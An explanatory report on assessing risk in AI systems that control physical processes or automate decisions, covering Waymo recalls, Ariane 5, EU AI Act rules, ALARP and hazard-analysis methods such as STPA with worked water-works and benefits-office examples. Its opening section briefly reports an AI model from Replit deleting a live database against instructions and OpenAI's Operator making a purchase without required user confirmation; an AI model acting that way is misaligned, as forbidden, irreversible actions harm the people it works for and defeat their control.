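# Risk assessment for AI systems that control physical processes or automate decisions

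## What is assessed and the terms used

Risk assessment of an AI system that controls physical processes or automates decisions means finding out how the system could cause harm, how likely and serious that harm would be, and what would prevent it. Developers assess a system before they release it, and operators assess it before they rely on it. Regulators and outside reviewers then check those assessments. Engineers developed most of the methods before modern AI, for aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and chemical plants. Much of the difficulty is in determining how far those methods still apply when a computer has learned its behaviour from examples.

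The systems assessed fall roughly into four kinds. A driverless car steers and brakes using data from its sensors. An industrial controller reads instruments and sets valves, pumps or heaters. A claims program decides who receives a benefit, a loan or an insurance payment. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, accounts or machines. Most current agents run on a language model, the technology behind chatbots, and can edit a database or spend money.

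These systems are very different as machines, but in all of them an output can take effect without a person stopping it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a coding assistant whose user reads each suggestion before accepting it. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. Their examples include an assistant from the software company Replit, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the required confirmation from its user.

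A risk assessment should cover the whole system in its place of use. The same language model can draft a letter, where a mistake wastes a minute, or suspend someone's income. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, criticize the shift in attention from the safe use of AI to "safe AI".

Two invented examples illustrate the terms. At a water works serving 100,000 people, a learned controller sets the chlorine dose every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. The operator accepts at most one harmful overdose in 10,000 years. At a benefits office, an AI agent screens 200,000 claims a year, of which 1% are invalid. It flags 90% of the invalid claims and 5% of the valid ones, and it can suspend payment.

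### The terms

Engineering standards do not agree on every word. The meanings below are close to common use in safety engineering.

| Term | Meaning | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury, loss, damage or denial of a right that the assessment is meant to prevent | People fall ill from their tap water |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions | Over-chlorinated water is in the main |
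| Failure mode | A particular way in which a part or function does not do what is needed | The controller holds a high dose for too long |
| Risk | The likelihood of a harm taken together with its severity | How often an overdose would occur, and how ill it would make people |
| Reliability | How consistently the system does what is needed under the conditions its designers built it for | The share of doses in the right range on ordinary days |
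| Robustness | How well performance holds when inputs or surroundings differ from those conditions | Dosing after a storm has muddied the river |
| Security | Resistance to people who try to make the system fail or misuse it | Whether an intruder can falsify a sensor reading |
| Safeguard | Anything that prevents a hazard, stops it from becoming harm or limits the harm | A valve too narrow to pass a dangerous dose |

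A recall by Waymo, the American driverless-car company, shows how the terms differ in practice. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others on the road. After that release, some cars waiting for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and moved.

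The harm to prevent here was injury to a child crossing the road. The hazard was a car moving past the bus while children might be crossing, and the failure mode was the car setting off too early. Police issued 12 citations between late September and mid-November, but no car hit anyone. Assessors look for hazards instead of waiting to count accidents because a hazard can exist for weeks without causing harm. Nothing had broken, including the sensors, and the failure came from two functions that were each reasonable alone but combined badly.

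Waymo's average safety record was good when it announced the recall. Its chief safety officer said, in a statement carried by Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. This can be true even though its cars illegally passed school buses, because an average over millions of miles gives little information about one rare situation. A reviewer who sees only the average should ask which situations it covers.

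Reliability differs from safety for a related reason. Suppose the water controller sets the right dose 99.99% of the time. That is very reliable by everyday standards, but it still leaves ten or eleven wrong doses a year, and whether the system is safe depends on how wrong they are and whether anything catches them. A system can also be safe without being reliable, like a driverless car that never leaves the depot.

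A system can cause harm by doing exactly what its designers asked. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023) objects to AI developers who treat "the system does what we intended" as if it meant "the system is safe". In her example, a car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn. It could do so every time and still violate a separate safety requirement, which is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared.

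Robustness and security are also easy to confuse, because both concern unusual inputs. The water controller might average its last twenty chlorine readings so that a noisy sensor hardly affects it. Averaging does not help if an intruder makes every reading slightly too low, and the controller then adds chlorine to correct a shortage that does not exist. Unlike random noise, an attacker looks for the pattern that works. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the surroundings from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Because an attack can end in physical harm, a safety assessment has to cover attacks as well.

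### Random faults and design faults

The school-bus recall involved no broken part, which matters for how risk is calculated. Much of safety engineering developed around parts that break. A seal wears out, radiation flips a bit in a chip, or a pump motor burns out. It is impossible to predict exactly when an individual part will fail this way, but a large number of identical parts will fail at a steady rate. A manufacturer can run a thousand pumps for a year, count the failures and publish the rate.

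Failure rates like these make backups easy to justify. If two pumps each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and they fail independently, multiplying those chances gives a one in a million chance that both fail that year.

A design fault, by contrast, is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. Engineers call this a systematic failure. If two computers run the same faulty program, a reading that triggers the fault will make both fail together. If that reading occurs in one year out of 1,000, the chance of losing both computers to it in a given year is still one in 1,000, so the second computer gives no protection against that fault.

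The first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, failed after a software error in its inertial reference systems, the units that measure position and movement. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number linked to horizontal motion grew too large for the format the program was converting it to. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and had protected four of them. This was one of the other three, which they had believed were physically limited or had a wide margin.

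The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any error of this kind, on the assumption that the hardware had failed and the backup would be healthy. The backup ran the same program and shut down too. The rocket veered, broke up and exploded. The Inquiry Board traced the shutdown rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures. It also found that nobody had tested the unit against Ariane 5's own trajectory, which would have exposed the fault on the ground. The software had been reliable, but on Ariane 5 it ran outside its old operating conditions, meaning the stated places, inputs, users and circumstances in which a system may run.

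Nuclear engineers also worry about identical systems failing together. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, cites operating experience in which simultaneous failures of digital control equipment came mainly from software faults shared by every identical copy. The usual defence is to build the backup to a different design.

Fleets of driverless cars show the pattern on a larger scale. On US recall forms, manufacturers report what share of the recalled products has the defect, which may be a few per cent for a bad batch of parts. For the school-bus fault it was 100% of 3,067 driving systems. It was also 100%, of 3,791 systems, in a 2026 recall that NHTSA lists for cars that could detect a flooded lane and slow down but might not stop. The errors also occur close together in time. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes seven of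 its cars entering freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Because the cars were running copies of one program and met similar roadworks, seven such errors in one day are less surprising than seven independent breakdowns would be.

Khlaaf argues that AI developers have borrowed techniques from hardware safety without noticing the assumptions behind them. The techniques require parts with a known function and a measured failure rate, and a learned model has neither. Analysts who use them examine each part separately, so they can miss failures that arise while every part works. Even a careful count of failures does not show which design decision causes them and therefore has to change.

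Testers can estimate a program's error rate by running it on a random sample of real inputs, so her claim that it is technically infeasible to measure software safety through random failures needs some qualification. But the estimate holds only for that version of the program and that mix of inputs. Waymo could not have learned from any amount of driving before the August 2025 release how often its cars would pass school buses in October. A reviewer who finds a failure rate in an assessment can usefully ask which version produced it, on what inputs, and whether anyone has multiplied the rates of two copies as if they were independent.

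### Why learned systems are harder still

Engineers of conventional safety software worked around the missing failure rates by setting a target for how rarely a safety function may fail when called upon. The stricter the target, the more rigorous the methods they must use to specify, write and check the code. To the extent that this works, it does so because a program's behaviour follows from its design. Khlaaf objects that machine learning breaks this link, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An engineer could read every line of the water controller's training code and not find the rule that connects muddy water to the chlorine dose. The controller learned that rule from the plant's past records, and if those records contain no flood, nobody chose how it will respond to one.

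Often there is no complete specification to check a system against. It is easy to write down a safe range for chlorine but hard to specify how to recognise a construction zone, because zones vary without limit and drivers identify them by a sort of common sense. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this the specification bottleneck. Testers and verifiers need explicit criteria, but the safety requirements for such systems are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

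Reading a finished model does not help much because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything to an inspector individually. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that a small change in the input can produce a very different output, so a correct answer in one case is weak evidence about similar cases, and there are far too many cases to test them all. Large conventional programs are also too big to test exhaustively, so the difference is partly one of degree, but a programmer can usually trace a wrong output in a conventional program to a line of code. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) stress in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that people largely discover the behaviour of learned parts by experiment.

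Agents built on language models add a further problem, since repeating the same experiment can give a different result. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two standard sets of tasks, running each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, but rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the servers still cause some variation. Their consistency score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and only 0.36 for one that succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Two sets of tasks are a narrow base, and the result does not transfer to a car or a chlorine pump. It is directly relevant to the benefits office, where an agent that passes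 a claim on Monday might suspend the identical claim on Tuesday, and a test that ran each claim once would not show this.

AI systems can still have ordinary bugs. Khlaaf cites research in which a coding error produced an invalid number, which passed into an autonomous vehicle's software and caused uncontrolled acceleration. The learned part of a system sits inside much conventional software, and the older methods still apply to that software.

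### The order of the work

Assessors begin by describing the system and its operating conditions and deciding how much risk is acceptable, so that they know what counts as a failure and when to stop. They then look for ways the system can fail, test it in unfamiliar conditions, measure its reliability and examine what an attacker could do. If the system makes decisions about people, they work out who is harmed by its errors, and for any system they try to anticipate effects that will appear only in use. Next they choose safeguards and check that these work, including any person whose job is to catch mistakes. The evidence goes into a safety case, a written argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use, and someone decides whether to release it. Monitoring after release regularly sends assessors back to an earlier step, because the software and surroundings change and real use produces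 cases that no tester thought of. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the life cycle (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*). Waymo, for example, had a fix for freeway construction zones on all its driverless cars by 29 June 2026. In November, days after California barred the cars from its freeways, the company issued two more recalls, one of which again concerned closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, the entire driverless fleet.

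## Describing the system and setting the acceptable risk

Before anyone tests a system, its assessors should write down what the system is, the conditions it will operate in, and how much harm is acceptable. A team can easily change these later to suit its test results. If its car fails in fog, it can declare fog outside the operating conditions, and if the car exceeds the harm limit, it can argue that the limit was too strict. Such changes are sometimes right, but a reviewer can judge them only by comparing them with a dated earlier version.

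### What the description contains

A useful description starts with a purpose specific enough to test whether the system achieves it. For example, "keep chlorine at the outlet within a stated range" can be tested, but "optimise chlorine dosing" is too vague. The assessor then describes the operating conditions and the foreseeable misuse, which is mostly ordinary staff taking shortcuts. For each action the system can take on its own, the assessor records how fast it happens and whether anyone can undo it. The assessor also lists the outside suppliers and the people the system could harm, many of whom will not know the system exists.

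| | The water works | The benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep chlorine in the treated water within a set range | Find the invalid claims among 200,000 a year |
| Foreseeable misuse | Staff leave the controller running while a faulty sensor awaits repair | Managers treat a flag as proof of fraud |
| Operating conditions | River water like that in the plant's past records, with working sensors | The claim types, forms and languages that the office has tested |
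| Permitted actions | Set the chlorine dose | Read a claim and its documents, flag it, suspend payment |
| Speed | A new dose every five minutes | Seconds per claim |
| Reversibility | The next setting corrects the dose, but staff must flush water already in the main | The office can restore payment, but cannot undo an eviction |
| Suppliers | The controller's developer and the makers of its sensors | The company that runs the language model |
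| People at risk | 100,000 customers, especially those on dialysis at home, and staff who handle chlorine | Claimants and their families |

The water controller makes 288 settings a day, one every five minutes, which is too many for a person to approve individually. How much that matters depends on how long treated water takes to reach the first tap, because staff have only that long to notice a bad dose and close a valve. If the water takes two hours, the controller makes 24 settings in that time, compared with two if it takes ten minutes.

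At the benefits office, 2,000 of the 200,000 claims are invalid. The agent flags 1,800 of them and misses 200. It also flags 5% of the 198,000 valid claims, which is 9,900, so more than five in six of its flags are on valid claims. If the agent suspends payment on every flag, those 9,900 claimants lose income until someone corrects the mistake. Recording the suspension as reversible because a clerk can lift it in a minute would overlook effects that are harder to reverse, such as a claimant's missed rent.

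The list of permitted actions should cover everything the system is able to do, including things its instructions forbid. Replit's assistant could delete a live database against instructions because it had the necessary access. If the benefits agent's account can change a claimant's bank details, the list should include that action even though nobody intends the agent to do it.

A description often goes out of date because of a supplier, since a company that hosts a model can replace it without any action by the operator. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, recommends using contracts to require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and where the models are hosted. Suppliers should also tell customers if they discover that the AI can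 give improper advice or act inappropriately, and operators should be able to switch AI features off. The benefits office would also want notice before its supplier changes the language model, so that it can test the new one.

### Whether AI should do the job

The nine agencies wrote their guidance for operational technology, the computers and devices that run physical equipment. They advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before turning to AI. The comparison should cover security, performance, complexity, cost and the effect on safety, as well as whether the organisation has the staff and equipment to maintain an AI system.

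A water works can already use a conventional controller, which raises the chlorine dose in proportion to the flow and corrects it using a chlorine reading downstream. It has few settings, and an engineer can work out in advance how it will respond to muddy water. The learned controller has to offer a benefit that justifies giving up this predictability, such as steadier chlorine levels after storms, and its developer should be able to say how much steadier. At the benefits office, a simple rule that compares stated income with tax records might catch many of the invalid claims. In that case, only the invalid claims that the agent catches and the rule misses should count as the agent's benefit.

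CISA and its partners illustrate the comparison with a fictional operator that wants AI to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The operator defines success in advance as 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It also limits side effects, for example by capping network bandwidth use at 80%, and requires false alarms to be rare.

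The example shows how to set targets early, but it covers risk poorly. It lists only the risk that staff might replace equipment too soon. It omits the opposite error, in which the system gives no warning, staff who have come to trust it skip an inspection, and the generator fails. It also doesn't define "rare" with a number, so the operator could call almost any rate of false alarms acceptable after seeing it.

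The AI's intended place in the plant also matters. The agencies use the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial site into levels. Sensors and valves are at level 0, the local controllers that regulate them are at level 1, and the systems that supervise a process or a whole site are at levels 2 and 3. Business networks make up levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 to detect anomalies, forecast maintenance or recommend actions to operators. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, on data exported from the plant.

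The chlorine controller would sit at level 1. The agencies' examples at that level are small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. A learned model that chooses a chemical dose around the clock goes further than these, and the agencies recommend limiting active control by AI without a person involved. The operator could move the model up a level, where it would suggest a dose range to staff and the conventional controller would set the dose.

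The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They argue that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and that language models can produce plausible but false information. This is expert judgement, and the agencies cite no experiment for it. Models have improved since December 2025, but the inconsistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured in models released up to mid-2026 supports the same caution. The statement still allows a language model to summarise maintenance logs, so long as nobody relies on the summary to decide whether a machine is safe to run.

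### Ways to set the limit

A numerical target is the easiest kind of limit to check a design against. The water works accepts one harmful overdose in 10,000 years, which at 105,120 doses a year is one in about 1.05 billion doses. The operator has to decide what to count in order to state the figure, and engineers can use it to compare two designs or divide the allowance among several causes.

The definition of a harmful overdose has to include both a concentration and a duration. The US limit for chlorine in drinking water, four milligrams per litre, would be a poor choice because it applies to a running annual average. A full day at 40 milligrams per litre would raise the year's true average by only about a tenth of a milligram per litre. The target also covers only overdosing. A controller that never added chlorine would meet it but let bacteria through, so the operator needs a second limit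 for too little chlorine.

People can weaken a numerical target without changing the number. They can raise the concentration that counts as harmful, or exclude flood days from the operating conditions even though the works must still supply water on those days. They can also state the rate for each works rather than for all of them together. One overdose in 10,000 years sounds remote for a single works, but if 500 works use the same controller, that rate means an average of one overdose every 20 years among them. A reviewer should recalculate the result using the original definitions and ask for a list of everything the team excluded.

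Another approach is to require the system to do at least as well as the people it replaces. This is easy to explain to the public, and it avoids rejecting a system for errors that people make more often. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires the government's safety principles to aim for driverless cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

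Whether the agent's risk looks acceptable depends on what it is compared with, and a benefits office may not know how often its own staff wrongly stop a payment, because it learns only of the cases that people appeal. It depends just as much on the measure. The agent decides 189,900 of the 200,000 claims correctly, an accuracy of 94.95%, but a program that approved every claim would score 99% without catching any invalid ones. A team could make the agent pass by reporting the share of invalid claims caught, or fail by reporting accuracy. The office should therefore set separate limits for missed invalid claims, wrong suspensions and the time taken to correct a wrong suspension. Even if the agent and the staff make the same number of mistakes, the agent's may fall on different people, such as claimants with irregular earnings, and comparing totals would not show this.

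British safety law takes a third approach, requiring employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call the result "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The British safety regulator adds an upper limit, normally a one in 10,000 chance of death a year for a member of the public. Barring exceptional circumstances, the regulator treats any risk above that limit as unacceptable, whatever the cost of reducing it.

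Suppose that the water works already meets its target, and that a second chlorine sensor with an automatic shut-off would reduce overdoses from one in 10,000 years to one in 100,000. If an overdose would cost £50 million in illness and clean-up, the expected saving is:

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × £50 million = £4,500 a year

If the sensor costs £6,000 a year and saves £4,500, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would reject it. Under ALARP the operator should probably still install it, because the cost is not grossly more than the saving. The main strength of this approach is that operators are expected to keep looking for improvements after they meet a target. Its weakness is that the answer depends on estimates the operator usually supplies. If the operator puts the cost of an overdose at £10 million, the saving falls to £900 a year, and the sensor costs almost seven times what it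 saves. Delay also makes precautions easier to reject, because most cost more to add once the plant is running. Reviewers should therefore check which precautions the team rejected, what figures it used, and which precautions it never considered.

The car industry usually states the acceptable risk as "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, defines an unreasonable risk as one that people would judge unacceptable in a given context by society's moral standards. Waymo uses the phrase for the test its software must pass before release. The wording lets a safety team consider things that a single number leaves out. For example, the team could call it unreasonable for cars to pass stopped school buses, whatever the cars' crash record, without calculating how many children they would injure.

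But a team under pressure to release can find almost any result reasonable. The standard becomes firmer if the developer names the people who will make the judgement, keeps them independent of the release schedule, and lists beforehand some findings that would block release regardless of the averages. The approaches work best together. The water works could set separate numerical limits for overdoses and underdoses, apply ALARP below both, and treat a few events, such as dosing from a sensor that staff know is faulty, as unacceptable however rarely they occur.

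### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, only providers of high-risk systems must set a figure for acceptable risk and justify it. The Act itself contains no such figure. A provider is, broadly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use.

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act and needs an outside conformity assessment. It can also have a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a plain-language overview, includes among its examples of high-risk uses safety components in critical infrastructure and certain systems that control access to essential public services. An Annex III system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only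 performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

The benefits agent fairly clearly falls under Annex III, which includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, or to reduce or revoke them. Because the agent evaluates individuals from their personal data, the office could hardly call the agent's work merely preparatory, even if an officer confirmed every suspension. The office would also have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

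The chlorine controller is harder to classify. Article 6 required the European Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026, and the Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The draft's examples include two safety components for drinking water: a pressure sensor and a system that predicts sewage overflows. None covers dosing. The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes in its briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* that the draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, efficiency or cost. A supplier might therefore hope to avoid the rules by selling the controller as a way to save chlorine.

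The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment made in July 2026, makes this harder. It excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. A controller that can put a dangerous dose of chlorine into a water main appears to qualify, however it is marketed. Fitting a valve too narrow to pass such a dose might not change that, because too little chlorine can also make people ill.

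The draft guidelines also limit the infrastructure rules to operators that national governments have designated "critical entities", according to McCann FitzGerald. The same controller could therefore be high-risk under these rules at one plant but not at another that serves just as many people, so an assessor should not treat the legal class as a measure of risk.

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of systems in the class to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to evaluate those that arise in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. This appears stricter than ALARP because it does not mention cost, but the article covers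 only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

Providers must bring the residual risk, which is the risk left once safeguards are in place, to a level "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. Article 9 does not specify who judges or by what standard, so a provider could use any of the approaches above. It does require testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand. This guards against providers moving a threshold after they see the results, but only if a regulator can see when they set it.

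The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, including by tampering with training data. If a system goes on learning in use, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The benefits office could create such a loop by training a new version of its agent on the old version's flags. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions on both subjects. In practice, a provider can also choose a flattering metric, such as the 99%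 accuracy of a program that approves everything.

Harmonised standards are meant to make words like "appropriate" more precise. They are technical standards that the EU formally recognises, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act's matching requirements. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers quality management, which Article 17 requires, according to *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body. The rest, including those for Articles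 9 and 15, were still in development in October. In late November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, partly because the standards were missing. Under the European Union's July amendment, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include the benefits agent, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers a model of system rather than each unit, so a supplier that lawfully sells one controller before the deadline can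 keep selling identical ones afterwards. The amendment does not settle whether retraining a controller on another year of plant records counts as a significant design change.

Articles 9 and 15 do not apply directly to driverless cars. EU lawmakers will instead write corresponding requirements into the laws that govern vehicles, and the July amendment extended this approach to machinery.

Other jurisdictions regulate the harm more than the technology. The American agencies behind the CISA guidance say it is voluntary and does not override existing legal obligations, such as the limits on chlorine in drinking water. In Britain, the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable covers the public as well as employees, and applies whether a learned model, a conventional controller or a person sets the dose. A water company there could not avoid the duty by arguing that its controller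 only saves chlorine. If prosecuted, it would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

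## Finding the ways it can fail

Once an operator has described a system and set a limit on harm, assessors look for ways the system could exceed that limit. Engineers call this hazard analysis. It needs only drawings, procedures and people who know the plant, so a team can start before the system is built, when design changes cost little. The result is a list of hazards and their causes, with requirements that would prevent them. Later tests mostly check what is on this list, so a hazard missing from it may go untested.

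More than 100 safety analysis techniques are in industrial use, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). The four below differ mainly in where the analyst starts.

### Four starting points

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides the system into parts, asks how each one could fail, and traces how each failure would affect the whole system. At the water works, one row of the resulting table would cover the chlorine sensor. Dirt on its probe might make it read too low, and the controller would then add too much chlorine. Teams usually score the rows to decide which to deal with first. Going through the parts in turn makes it hard to forget one, but FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it can miss harm that occurs only when two failures combine.

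To build a fault tree, an analyst works backwards from an accident, asking what could cause it and then what could cause each of those causes, until they are simple enough to need no further breakdown. An AND gate joins causes that must occur together, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

Suppose that an overdose at the water works requires both a dangerous dose and a failure by staff to respond to the chlorine alarm. The dangerous dose could come from a sensor that reads low, which happens six times in 1,000 years, or a pump that jams open, which happens four times in 1,000 years. If staff miss one alarm in 100, the tree gives:

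(0.006 + 0.004) × 0.01 = 0.0001 overdoses a year, or one in 10,000 years

That just meets the operator's limit. But if the alarm uses the same sensor as the controller, a low reading both causes the dangerous dose and keeps the alarm silent:

0.006 + (0.004 × 0.01) = 0.00604 overdoses a year, or about one in 166 years

A "minimal cut set" is a group of events that is enough to cause the accident, but only if all of them occur. Looking for sets with only one event is a quick way to find a shared weakness like this sensor. The calculation omits one important branch, in which the controller chooses a dangerous dose, because a learned model does not come with a failure rate.

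A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts with a deviation from what the designers intended. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports that a team of five or six people with different expertise usually carries it out. The team applies guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than", to each intention in the design. At the water works, one intention is that the storage tank holds chlorine solution. "Other than" might prompt someone to ask what would happen if a delivery driver pumped acid into the tank. The mixture would release chlorine gas, which could injure staff, and an assessment of the AI alone would miss this hazard.

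System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from a control relationship, in which a person or machine gives commands and receives information about their effect. Leveson and Thomas (2018) stress in their STPA handbook that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was meant to shut down its engines when it touched the ground. Sensors in its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements, so the software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA could have caught the problem if an analyst had listed "signals a landing too early" as a failure mode of the sensor. STPA makes the problem harder to miss, because the analyst has to ask when the command to shut down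 the engines would be unsafe.

### STPA at the water works

The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. At the water works, the main loss is illness from tap water, and the two hazards are water entering the main with too much chlorine or with too little. Suppose the works makes "too much" checkable by setting a limit of five milligrams per litre for water entering the main at any time. A hazard should be something the operator can prevent, such as sending out under-chlorinated water after a storm muddies the river, rather than the storm itself.

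The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what information comes back. The learned controller commands the dosing pump and receives readings from the sensor at the outlet. Staff can change the controller's target or switch it off, and they see its readings, its alarms and the results of laboratory samples. Managers decide how many staff are on duty and how soon a faulty sensor must be repaired, and the supplier can install a new version of the controller. Drawing the diagram can itself expose gaps. For example, if laboratory results arrive the next morning, the night shift's only information about the chlorine level comes from the controller's own sensor.

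In the third step, the analyst checks each command for unsafe control actions, which are cases where giving the command, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration creates a hazard. This table covers the controller's command to raise the dose.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The controller does not raise the dose when muddy water uses up the chlorine | Too little chlorine |
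| Given | The controller raises the dose when the water already has enough | Too much chlorine |
| Mistimed | The controller raises the dose again before the last increase has reached the sensor | Too much chlorine |
| Wrong duration | The controller keeps up a storm dose after the river has cleared | Too much chlorine |

Each entry has to state the circumstances, because raising the dose is often the right thing to do. The analyst then repeats the exercise for the other commands, including those that people give. For example, staff might switch the controller off too late, or the supplier might install a new version during a flood.

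Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe control action could happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios. Some involve a fault, such as a dirty sensor, perhaps combined with staff who know about the fault and leave the controller running until the repair.

In other scenarios, the system exceeds a limit even though no component fails. Suppose that treated water passes through a tank before it reaches the sensor at the outlet. It takes 10 minutes to cross the tank by day, but an hour at night, when people use little water. The target for chlorine is one milligram per litre. When the reading drops to 0.5, the controller adds another 0.5 at each five-minute setting until the reading is back on target. By day it makes two increases before the first one reaches the sensor, and chlorine at the outlet peaks at 1.5 milligrams per litre. At night it makes 12, and the peak is 6.5, which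 is over the limit. The sensor is accurate, the pump carries out every command, and the controller does what worked in the records it learned from, which were mostly from daytime.

Control engineers know this problem well, and a conventional controller would normally allow for the delay, but nobody can look up whether a learned controller does. The analyst therefore turns the scenario into a requirement that a tester can check, such as "At every flow in the operating conditions, if chlorine at the outlet drops to 0.5 milligrams per litre, the controller must restore it to one without exceeding two." A requirement that "the controller must take account of delay" would be too vague.

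The controller in the example would pass this test at daytime flow and fail it at night. The requirement also reveals a gap in the description of the water works, whose operating conditions cover river water and working sensors but not flow. One fix is to have the controller wait for each increase to reach the sensor before making the next, but it would then need two hours at night to recover from a reading of zero, instead of about one. Water with too little chlorine would enter the main during that time, so the analyst has to check the fix against that hazard as well.

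### Applying STPA to AI

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where people broadly agree on what counts as an accident. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems from medicine and creative work. One used linear regression, a simple statistical method, to warn of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The others were a system that learned by trial and error and a text-to-image generator. STPA's four steps needed few changes. The method already defines a loss as the violation of something a stakeholder values, so unfair treatment can count as a loss as well as injury.

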